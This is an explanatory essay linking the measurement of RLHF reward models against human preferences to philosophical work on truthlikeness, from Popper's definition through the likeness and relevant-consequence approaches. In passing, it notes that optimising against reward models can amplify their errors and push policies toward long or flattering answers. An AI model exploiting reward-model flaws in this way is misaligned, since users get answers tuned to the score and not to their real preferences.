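# Measuring how close learned reward models come to human preferences

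## What does a reward model learn, and what is it meant to match?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output with a single number. Its input is usually a prompt and one answer, and developers train it to predict which answers people prefer. They need it because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can choose between two answers. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts: collecting human preferences, fitting a reward model to them, and then training the language model to produce answers that score well.

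In that last part, the reward model replaces the people and scores answers that no person has read. Some of its scores differ from what people would have said. Since any two reward models will both make such errors, choosing between them requires an account of what would make one closer to human preferences than the other.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short, blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the colour comes from the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first. The training record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and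 the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reasons. Annotators sometimes rank several answers at once, which produces more pairs from the same amount of reading. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

The network that learns from these records is a language model with a different last step. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number.

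To connect that number with people's choices, developers assume a model of choosing that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model scores one answer 2 and the other 1, the difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

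Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a two-way classification. With scores of 2 and 1 the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. Now let a hundred annotators judge the same pair, and let 73 choose the first. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. A gap of 2 would fit the majority better and the minority much worse, and the average would rise from 0.58 to 0.67. With enough judges, the fitted gap thus reflects how divided they were. Most data sets have one judge per pair, so the network has to pick up the degree of division from similar pairs, and a single label on its own always rewards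 a wider gap. Developers usually run through the data only once to limit this kind of overfitting.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit model, a standard tool economists use to analyse choices between two options. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". One limit is that it gives each answer a single score, so no set of scores can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

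Reward models no longer all produce a single score. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, also describe generative reward models, in which a language model writes out a judgement, and implicit ones, in which the reward comes from the probabilities that the model under training assigns to answers. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a further move towards rubrics, which list the criteria an answer must meet. These systems still rank answers from better to worse, so the question of how closely they match human preferences applies to them too.

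### From scores to behaviour

A policy is the behaviour under training: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chat model the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. In the reinforcement-learning step, developers adjust the policy π to raise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the first term is the average score of the policy's answers y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_ref. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of departing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, shows how indirect the human contribution can be. Its developers took prompts from a public data set, ignored that data set's own preference labels during training, and let an existing open reward model produce every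 reward. Whatever human judgement reached the policy came through a model that another team had built.

Reward models also have simpler uses. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Rejection sampling selects answers in the same way, often from 10 to 30 per prompt, and then trains the policy on them. These methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that score high by mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that RLHF can amplify errors in the reward model and a bias towards long or flattering answers.

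A reward function's effect on behaviour depends on how it ranks policies. If we ignore the drift penalty, a policy's value is its average reward, and the policy ordering ranks all policies by value. This ordering contains more information than a ranking of answers, so two reward functions can rank every answer the same way and still disagree about which policy is better. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. One reward function scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, and another scores them 2, 0.5 and 0. Both rank A above B and B above C. A policy that always answers B has a value of 1.5 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. A policy that chooses A or C by coin flip has a value of 1 under both. The always-B policy is therefore better under the first function but worse under the second.

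Regret measures the effect of such disagreements as the true reward lost by choosing according to the learned reward instead of the true one. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) defines a policy's regret as the value of the best available policy minus its own. If the first set of scores above is the true one and a developer uses the second to choose between the two policies, the developer chooses the coin-flip policy, which has a regret of 0.5. If a policy that always answers A is also available, it scores highest under both sets, so the developer chooses it and the regret is zero. Regret therefore depends on the available policies as much as on the reward model. For this reason, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on comparing reward functions, considers every switch from one policy to another that the learned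 reward favors, including switches between two mediocre policies.

Comparing reward functions also requires a distance that ignores harmless differences. A mathematical distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero from a thing to itself, and is never longer than a detour through a third thing. An ordinary metric also requires the distance between different things to be greater than zero. A pseudometric drops that requirement, so two different objects can have distance zero when they count as equivalent. A pseudometric suits reward functions because different ones can rank policies identically. For instance, doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

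However, doubling the scores matters for some purposes, so whether two reward models are equivalent depends on what they are supposed to match. Doubling turns scores of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, which raises the predicted chance of preferring the first answer from 73% to 88%. It also changes the outcome of training under a fixed drift penalty, just as halving β would.

### Four possible targets

The most concrete target is the collected labels. Developers can compute exactly how well a reward model fits them, using the training loss. But the labels depend partly on how they were collected. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint. An annotator with no real preference can record a tie on the first scale but must pick a side on the second.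 In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) prefer the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without implying that the model accurately represents human values.

Labels are a sample of a population's choices. If the reward model is meant to match the population, its target for each pair of answers, A and B, is the share of people who would choose A. A network could memorise every label and still get these shares wrong, or get them right for paid annotators but wrong for the eventual users. It is also unclear what the model should aim for when members of the population disagree. The wording of the task further limits what the labels measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators typically answer a specific question, such as how well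 a response follows the instructions. Their answers judge one kind of goodness in one context, and a reward model fitted to them is unlikely to hold up in other contexts.

People may choose differently on reflection than when they answer quickly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Quick answers can be wrong because people are biased, lack expert knowledge, or don't have time to think the question through. For example, whether an injury counts as medical malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law. The target is then the answer a person would give without these limits, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The same article expresses doubt that this concept is well defined for actual humans. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic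 Alignment* (2025) gives a reason for this doubt. People form their preferences in unfamiliar contexts by reflecting, so there may be no finished preference to match beforehand.

These targets can differ for a single pair of answers. Suppose 73 in 100 people would pick answer A to the malpractice question because it sounds confident, but the one annotator who labelled the pair preferred the other answer. Suppose too that most of the 73 would change their minds after reading the relevant law. A reward model that scores A higher would match the population's current preference but contradict both the label and the preference most people would hold on reflection.

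The remaining target is the ranking of behaviours that a set of preferences implies. This is the closest to what developers want, since they train a reward model to get a good policy. Lambert and Calandra (2023) stress in *The Alignment Ceiling* that RLHF assumes both that the reward model captures human preferences and that the optimiser extracts the right signal from it. Lambert calls accuracy on comparisons "a proxy for a proxy".

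Using people's choices to rank behaviours also requires assuming that the share of people who prefer one option reflects how much the difference matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 99 people in 100 prefer a text without a typing error to the same text with one, the gap in score is 4.6. If they split 60 to 40 over a piece of medical advice, the gap is 0.4. Averaging these scores rewards a policy far more for avoiding typing errors than for giving the better advice, although the advice may matter far more to everyone involved.

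### Better and worse among wrong models

Whichever target one picks, actual reward models fail to match it in some cases. *C2* (2026), a paper on rubric-based reward modelling, notes that models with a single score react to superficial features and generalise poorly outside the domain of their training data. Developers still routinely rank these imperfect models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 over four benchmarks for its rubric-based method, against 84.3 for the strongest open single-score model. Both systems get many test items wrong, but the comparison still seems meaningful. If it is, there must be a sense in which one wrong model is closer to human preferences than another. Philosophers of science have studied the same puzzle about false theories under the name of truthlikeness.

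In one sense of "closer", containment, a reward model is closer than another if it is right wherever the other is right, and in some further cases too. This is the least disputable sense because it doesn't require weighing one error against another, but it is also very demanding. If the two scores above were shares of the same thousand comparisons, the higher-scoring system would be wrong on 106 of them, and the benchmark averages could not rule out that the lower-scoring one was right on all 106.

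Another way is to choose a measure of distance and call the model with the smaller distance closer. Any two models can then be compared, but the result can depend on the measure. Suppose two models are tested on ten comparisons. The first orders nine correctly, each with a reward gap of 1, and one incorrectly, with a gap of 10. The second orders eight correctly and two incorrectly, always with a gap of 1. The first model has better accuracy, 90% against 80%, but worse average cross-entropy loss, 1.28 against 0.51, because a confident mistake adds a large loss.

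The third way is to compare results. Developers use each reward model to train a policy or select answers, and the closer model is the one that leads to better behaviour according to the target preferences. *Open Rubric System* includes a similar test, in which its method replaced a single-score model during reinforcement learning and the resulting policies did better on public evaluations. Such tests come closest to the purpose of a reward model. According to Skalse and colleagues, they are also very resource-intensive, and when a policy turns out badly it is hard to tell whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault.

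## How can one false theory be closer to the truth than another?

The philosopher Karl Popper took up the problem of ranking false theories in the early 1960s because his view of science depended on solving it. He thought that science aims at the truth and makes progress, but that its theories are probably false and will be replaced by other false theories. These beliefs are consistent only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others, since otherwise replacing one false theory with another would not be progress.

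The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the number of planets in the solar system, which is 8, as an example. Saying there are 9 is false, but much closer to the truth than saying there are 9 billion. Among true statements, "between 7 and 9" is closer to the whole truth than "0 or more". A false statement can also be closer to the whole truth than a true one. For example, "there are 9 planets" is arguably closer than "the number of planets is something other than 9".

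Closeness to the truth is different from probability. "There are 0 or more planets" is certain to be true, because it rules out nothing. A theory that rules out more is more likely to be false, so scientists who wanted only probable theories would end up with uninformative ones. A measure of truthlikeness has to reward both accuracy and information, and philosophers since Popper have disputed how to combine them.

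### Popper's definition and why it fails

Popper's definition starts from a language for discussing a subject. The set T of all true sentences in that language is the whole truth about the subject, as far as the language can express it. A theory is a set of sentences that includes all of its own logical consequences. For example, the theory that there are 9 planets includes the true sentence that there are more than 5 planets and the false sentence that the number of planets is odd. The true sentences in a theory make up its truth content, and the false ones its falsity content. Every false theory has both, since logical truths follow from any theory.

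In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper called a theory A closer to the truth than a theory B if A has all of B's truths and no falsehoods that B lacks, and the two theories differ in at least one of these respects. With A_T for the truth content of A and A_F for its falsity content, the condition is

B_T ⊆ A_T and A_F ⊆ B_F, with at least one inclusion strict.

This defines closeness by containment, and it works well for true theories. They have no falsity content, so the theory that implies more is closer to the truth. Among true theories, T is the closest and the logical truths are the furthest away.

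In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition fails for false theories, the case he needed it for. According to *Popper on Truthlikeness* (Oddie, 1986), Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted result in 1970 without publishing it. As presented in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022), the proof depends on two specially built sentences. Let A be a false theory, B any other theory, and f a falsehood in A. For A to be closer to the truth than B, either A must have a truth that B lacks or B must have a falsehood that A lacks.

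Suppose A implies a truth t that B does not. A also implies the falsehood f, so it implies "f and t", which is false too. B does not imply "f and t", because then it would imply t. So A implies a falsehood that B does not, and the condition on falsity content fails.

Now suppose B implies a falsehood g that A does not. The sentence "if f then g" is true, because in this logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true. B implies this sentence because B implies g. A does not imply it, because A implies f and would then also imply g. So B implies a truth that A does not, and the condition on truth content fails.

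No false theory can therefore be closer to the truth than any other theory, true or false. This result is odd. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast, "hot, rainy and still", has one error, and another, "cold, dry and still", has three. The better forecast implies the truth "hot", but it therefore also implies the falsehood "hot and still", which the worse forecast does not imply. The worse forecast implies the falsehood "cold", and so also the truth "if it is still, it is cold", which does not follow from the better forecast.

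Counting true and false consequences doesn't show which false theory is closer to the truth either. Three features with two values each allow eight kinds of weather, and a complete description of any one of them has 128 consequences, if we count equivalent sentences once. Every wrong complete description has exactly 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, whether it contains one error or three.

Popper accepted the result. He was tempted to fall back on truth content alone, so that A would be closer to the truth than B if A had all of B's truths and some more. But this standard rewards a false theory simply for claiming more. Suppose A has all of B's truths but also implies a falsehood f. For every falsehood g in B, those truths include the conditional from the proof, "if f then g". Since A implies f, it also implies g, so A implies everything that B does. By this standard, "there are nine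 planets, all made of green cheese" is closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Critics call this the child's play objection, because anyone could improve a false theory by adding an arbitrary claim to it.

Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's definition as a more modest structural or "Pareto" criterion. Such a criterion ranks one thing above another if it is better in some respect and worse in none, but does not specify which respects count. If this reading is right, the trouble comes from counting every logical consequence as a separate respect.

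### Counting only relevant consequences

One repair keeps Popper's comparison but applies it only to relevant consequences. If a forecast has gained credit for "hot" and lost some for "dry", it seems pointless to give it more credit for "if cold, then dry".

Relevance is hard to define because the relevant consequences must together imply everything the theory implies. Suppose we count only basic facts and their negations as relevant, such as "hot" and "not rainy". Then "hot or rainy" has no relevant consequences, so it scores the same as an empty statement even though it carries information.

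Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds*, repair Popper's definition with "relevant elements". These are basic facts, their negations, and combinations of them joined by "or" in which every part is needed. "Dry" implies "dry or windy", but "windy" is not needed for the implication, so the combination does not count.

Both sentences from the Tichý-Miller proof are now excluded. "Hot and still" isn't counted separately because "hot" and "still" already count. "If it is still, it is cold" means the same as "windy or cold", which only adds an irrelevant alternative to "cold". Without these sentences, one false statement can be closer to the truth than another. Suppose the weather is hot and rainy. Then "hot and dry" is closer to the truth than "dry" because it adds a truth, and "dry" is closer than "cold and dry" because the latter adds a falsehood.

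This is still a comparison by containment, so a false statement can never count as closer to the truth than a true one, even an empty one, because only the false statement has false elements. Schurz and Weingartner address this with a numerical version that adds up weights assigned to the elements, which assumes that there are finitely many of them. The approach also works best in small languages like that of the weather example and is harder to extend to the languages in which scientists state real theories.

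### Measuring likeness between possible worlds

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, working separately in the 1970s, proposed a different repair. They began with possible worlds, complete ways things could be. The weather example has eight. A statement leaves some worlds open and rules out the rest, so "hot" leaves open the four hot ones. If we know how far each world is from the actual one, we can judge how close a statement is to the truth by the distances of the worlds it leaves open.

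For the weather, Tichý's distance between two worlds is the number of features on which they differ. A simple score for a statement is the average distance from the actual world to the worlds the statement leaves open. If it is actually hot, rainy and windy, the four hot worlds lie at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, so "hot" has an average of 1. The four cold worlds lie at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3, so "cold" has an average of 2.

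| Statement | Truth value | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | true | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | true | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | false | 1 |
| Hot | true | 1 |
| Hot and dry | false | 1.5 |
| Hot or not hot | true | 1.5 |
| Cold | false | 2 |
| Cold, dry and windy | false | 2 |
| Cold and dry | false | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | false | 3 |

These numbers match most people's judgements fairly well. "Hot, rainy and still" is false, but it ties with the true statement "hot" and does better than the tautology "hot or not hot". The child's play objection no longer applies, since a false statement can move closer to the truth or further from it as it becomes more specific. "Still" has an average of 2, which falls to 1 if we add "hot and rainy" and rises to 3 if we add "cold and dry".

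*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) connects the two repairs. It starts from consequences, giving a theory credit for the true basic claims it implies and subtracting credit for the false ones. It then adds partial credit for claims the theory does not fully imply. For example, "hot or rainy" does not imply "hot", but "hot" is true in two thirds of the worlds it allows, compared with half of all worlds. The paper proves that the resulting measure is equivalent to average distance.

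### Miller's translation argument

All of these distances count errors about heat, rain and wind. Miller objected that the result depends on this choice of features. He called weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so these three features can describe the same eight kinds of weather.

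| Weather | Errors in the usual terms | The same weather in Miller's terms | Errors in Miller's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (actual) | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The forecast with one error now has three, and vice versa. The facts have not changed, so closeness to the truth seems to depend on the language, even though truth itself does not. This framework dependence would be a problem for Popper, because whether science had progressed would depend on the vocabulary used to describe its theories. The relevant-consequence approach faces the same problem, since its relevant elements are built from basic terms.

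Miller defined the new words from the old ones, but the old words can equally well be defined from the new. For example, weather is rainy if and only if "hot" and "minnesotan" are both true or both false. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set. The problem is also not specific to this example. Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, generalise it and work out exactly which rearrangements of the possible worlds a translation can produce.

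Some defenders of likeness reply that only some features correspond to real divisions in nature, and that only errors about those features should count. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that mature science would have to discover which features these are. This makes distance from the truth objective again, but harder to know. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. In the usual terms, "cold, rainy and windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two forecasts agree about everything else. In Miller's terms it need not be closer, as the table shows. So we would need evidence about the weather and about which features are real, the latter perhaps from their role in causes and effects.

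Tichý replied that the translation does not preserve meaning. On his view, a possibility's identity depends partly on its position among the others. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are one change apart, while their supposed translations are three changes apart. The same two possibilities cannot be both one and three changes apart, so at least one of the translations must express something different from the original.

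The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is hard to accept. Two groups of forecasters could watch the same sky and draw what look like the same conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, to avoid this, a realist has to say that some frameworks really are better than others. So Tichý's reply seems to depend on real divisions in nature after all.

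The argument continues. In *Corroboration and uncertainty*, Eyre (2024) claims to dissolve it by including the uncertainty in every measurement and prediction. Eyre argues that, with uncertainty included, a change of variables preserves the ranking of predictions, at least in some important cases. Miller's result about ranking predictions would then hold only when uncertainty is zero, a limit that Eyre considers irrelevant to real science. This may well help scientists who compare predictions with measurements, but Popper's question was about distance from the exact truth, which involves no measurement error.

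### From worlds to statements

Even if everyone agreed on the features, and therefore on the distance between any two worlds, most statements are true in many possible worlds. The extension problem is how to combine those worlds' distances from the actual world into one distance for the statement.

Averaging distances can place a stronger true statement further from the whole truth than a weaker one, a consequence that Popper's followers reject. In the weather example, "hot, dry or windy" (at least one of the three) has an average distance of 1.43. "Hot or dry" is also true and rules out more possibilities, but its average distance is 1.5, the same as a tautology's.

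Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure avoids this. It averages the distance of the nearest world a statement leaves open and the sum of the distances of all the worlds it leaves open. The sum grows with every wrong world left open, so the stronger of two true statements always counts as closer to the truth. But "cold, dry and still" now scores (3 + 3)/2 = 3, while "cold and dry" scores (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, so by this measure a forecaster who had already made two errors would come closer to the truth by adding a third.

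Perhaps the principle that stronger truths are always closer is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a case for this with the number of planets. "Between 10 and 20 planets" is false, and it seems to get worse as one narrows it to "between 11 and 20", "between 12 and 20" and finally "20". Adding "or 8" to each statement makes them all true, and each is stronger than the one before, but it would be strange if this small addition turned a steady decline into a steady improvement. The argument has some force against the principle. It supports averaging less well, because the true statements' average distance from 8 rises from 6.4 to 8.4 but then falls to 6 for "8 or 20".

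Schurz and Weingartner consider the extension problem the main defect of the likeness approach. They argue that there are many ways to extend likeness between worlds to statements, and apparently no objective way to choose between them.

*An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (Zwart and Franssen, 2007) traces much of the disagreement to two ways of ordering statements. In the content order, one statement is at least as good as another if it rules out every wrong world that the other rules out. In the likeness order, it is at least as good if the nearest world it leaves open is at least as close to the actual world as the other's nearest, and likewise for the furthest. The two orders largely agree on true statements but often conflict on false ones. If it is hot and rainy, "cold and dry" ranks higher than "cold or dry" in the content order because it rules out more wrong worlds. But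 "cold or dry" ranks higher in the likeness order because it leaves open worlds with only one error, and its furthest world is no further away.

Zwart and Franssen asked whether a general rule could merge the two orders fairly, and treated this as a voting problem with two voters. They adapted conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had set for voting systems. If both orders put one statement above another, the merged order must do so too (unanimity). Its ranking of two statements may depend only on how the two orders rank that pair (independence). Neither order may determine the merged ranking of every pair that it ranks strictly (non-dictatorship). Zwart and Franssen proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. They could not apply Arrow's theorem directly because it assumes that the voters' rankings can occur in any combination, and some combinations of content and likeness rankings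 are impossible.

The proof first excludes the obvious compromise, which is to declare a tie whenever the orders conflict. Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy, and consider three statements:

- P leaves open only the cold, dry, still world.
- Q leaves open that world, the cold, rainy, windy world and the actual world.
- R leaves open the two wrong worlds that Q does, and also the cold, rainy, still world.

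The content order is P, Q, R, and the likeness order is Q, R, P. The orders conflict over P and Q and over P and R, so the rule ranks each pair as tied. Since Q and R are both tied with P, they must also be tied with each other. But both orders put Q above R, so the rule violates unanimity.

A rule could instead follow content in every direct conflict. If content ranks three statements in the order X, Y, Z, while X and Z tie on likeness and both beat Y, then unanimity puts X above Y. Content and likeness conflict over Y and Z, so the rule follows content and puts Y above Z. X must therefore rank above Z, although the two tie on likeness. By independence, the rule must follow content for every pair that ties on likeness, which makes content a dictator. A similar argument makes likeness the dictator if the rule follows likeness in direct conflicts.

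How much this proves depends on whether the two definitions capture the ideas behind them. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, objects to how Zwart and Franssen characterise both approaches. Schurz and Weingartner accept the theorem for theories represented as sets of possible worlds, but not for theories represented by their relevant elements. For the latter, they construct a likeness measure that provably agrees with their content order wherever that order can compare two theories.

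Zwart and Franssen suggest choosing the combination of content and likeness to suit the context. In their example, a classroom has 21 students, all female. One person answers that there are 20 students, all male, and another that there are exactly 19, all female. The first answer is better for someone fetching chairs, and the second for someone who needs to know the students' sex. Popper had moved in the same direction after his definition failed, writing that the problem might be solvable only by "a relativization to problems".

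## How does a learned reward model differ from a logical theory?

A theory in Popper's sense is a set of sentences, while a learned reward model is a function that produces scores. The question of how to rank wrong accounts arises for both, but this difference removes some of the difficulties in the philosophical debate and changes the form of others.

### An answer to every comparison

A logical theory can leave questions open. For example, a forecaster who is unsure about rain can predict only that it will be hot, and this prediction is less likely to be wrong because it claims less. A reward model that gives each answer a single score leaves no comparison open. Two scores are either equal or one is higher, so the model compares every pair of answers to every prompt, including prompts unlike any in its training data. In this respect it resembles a complete description of one possible world.

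A learned reward model gives a complete ranking of answers, so it leaves only one world open. This removes the extension problem, because there are no distances to combine. It also removes the conflict that Zwart and Franssen found between content and likeness, because no wrong complete description is better than another on content. We only have to measure the distance between two worlds, which here are two complete rankings of answers.

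A small difference in score is a definite forecast that people are almost evenly divided, not a weaker claim. If two answers score 1.1 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 52% of people prefer the higher-scoring one, which is badly wrong if nearly everyone prefers the other. The score does not distinguish a pair that divides people from one the model has learned nothing about. Best-of-N sampling ignores the size of the difference, since it keeps the top answer whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10.

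Developers can add the missing option to withhold an output. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes selective prediction, in which a system withholds its output when its uncertainty exceeds a limit set by the user, and passes the case to a person or a stronger model. This requires an estimate of uncertainty in addition to the score, which could come from the disagreement among several reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with ten scoring layers trained on the same data, on top of the same language model. The variance of their scores for a single answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, which means a typical spread of about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising one answer's score by 2 points turns a predicted even split between two answers into an 88% majority. Some of this spread may be harmless, because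 adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves its rankings unchanged.

A language model that writes out its judgement could reply that a question has no definite answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often fail to do this when a question about preferences doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Instead, they filled the gap with assumptions, for example by completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an option solved the problem in some settings but not others.

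### Consistency and counterexamples

Anyone who accepts a logical theory is committed to everything it implies, regardless of wording. A reward model instead computes a separate score for each text. These scores guarantee that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, but they don't guarantee that two answers keep their order when reworded.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a reward model's ranking of two answers changes when the text is altered in ways that should not affect which answer is better. The 28 alterations, applied to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, included paraphrasing, adding typing errors or quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. The accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing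 alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points in both categories. The size of the average drop depends on the choice of alterations, some of which were deliberately misleading.

Wu and colleagues found that part of a reward model's score on RewardBench's mathematics problems can come from recognising the format of the solution. The correct solution always gave its result in a box, and the incorrect one always gave it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

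Training can make reward models more consistent. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text, which reduced its accuracy drop on ordinary chat from 15.3 points to 7.9, but its accuracy on the unaltered pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. A reward model could be perfectly consistent and always wrong, so *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers diverse preferences, measures the stability of rankings across paraphrased prompts separately from their accuracy.

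Errors also have different consequences for theories and reward models. A single planet with an elliptical orbit refutes the law that all planets move in circles. If a reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer one answer, about 27 people in 100 should choose the other, so one such choice doesn't refute the prediction. If only 40 people in 100 chose the first answer, the prediction would be clearly wrong, off by about seven standard errors. Even then, the model's other predictions might be good, and its developers would normally keep it and count this as one error among many.

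Many scientific theories also make only probabilistic predictions, so this contrast with science is not sharp. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) compares the sources of error in deep networks and traditional scientific models and finds no fundamental difference. But the networks are far more flexible and have many more parameters, so developers can add a counterexample to the training data and retrain the network to fit it, although this may also change the scores of other answers.

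### Cycles

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Comparing three answers in pairs takes three comparisons with two possible results each, which makes eight combinations, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Some preference models judge both answers in a pair together, and they can produce all eight.

This extra freedom is useful if the target preferences contain cycles. According to *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), several experiments have found cycles in people's choices, but researchers disagree about how common they are. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed a model that can represent them. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version there are two numbers, and the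 strength of the preference for answer (x, y) over answer (u, v) is

xv − yu,

which the logistic function turns into a probability as before. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes x − u, the usual difference in scores. But if three answers lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next by 0.87, and the model predicts that 70% of people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

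Zhang and colleagues tested both designs on four data sets built from cyclic preferences. Their model got every comparison right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50% and 62.9% right. Single scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model was bound to score low. The test reused material from the training set, so it shows what each design can represent, not how well it generalises. On RewardBench, which does not consist of cycles, the new design led by 7.4 points with a small base model but only 1.3 points with a larger one.

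Cycles can also be mistakes. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare three AI systems' answers to the same instruction. They repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because language models tend to favour answers in a particular position. The judgements of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo still violated transitivity for 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three systems were compared, and most often when the systems were about equally good. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%. The weaker judge's higher rate suggests that many of these cycles come from poor judgement rather than from cycles in human preferences.

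A model that judges pairs can make few errors and still not give a consistent ranking. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, and the model agrees on the first two pairs but ranks c above a. Two of its three judgements are correct, but each answer is ranked below another. A developer who wants the best of the three needs an additional rule to choose one.

### Three answers and six rankings

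Popper's definition failed because, under it, no false theory could be closer to the truth than another. A small example shows when reward models have the same problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the target preferences rank them a > b > c. A reward model that gives them three different scores produces one of six rankings. The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that a ranking puts in the opposite order to the target.

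| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall distance | Distance if bc counts five times | Answers in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c (target) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a > c > b | bc | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| b > a > c | ab | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b > c > a | ab, ac | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c > a > b | ac, bc | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| c > b > a | ab, ac, bc | 3 | 7 | 2 |

If the human ranking is a > b > c, a reward model that ranks b > a > c is wrong only about the pair ab, while one that ranks b > c > a is wrong about both ab and ac. The first is closer to human preferences by containment, because the second makes the same error and one more. We can therefore sometimes tell which of two wrong reward models is closer to human preferences without weighing their errors.

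Containment orders 11 of the 15 possible pairs of rankings and leaves the other 4 undecided. For example, a > c > b is wrong about bc, and b > c > a is wrong about ab and ac, so neither set of errors contains the other. The ranking a > c > b has the smaller Kendall distance, 1 rather than 2. But if c is dangerous advice, and putting it above the harmless answer b is five times as bad as any other error, the weighted distances are 5 and 2, so b > c > a is closer.

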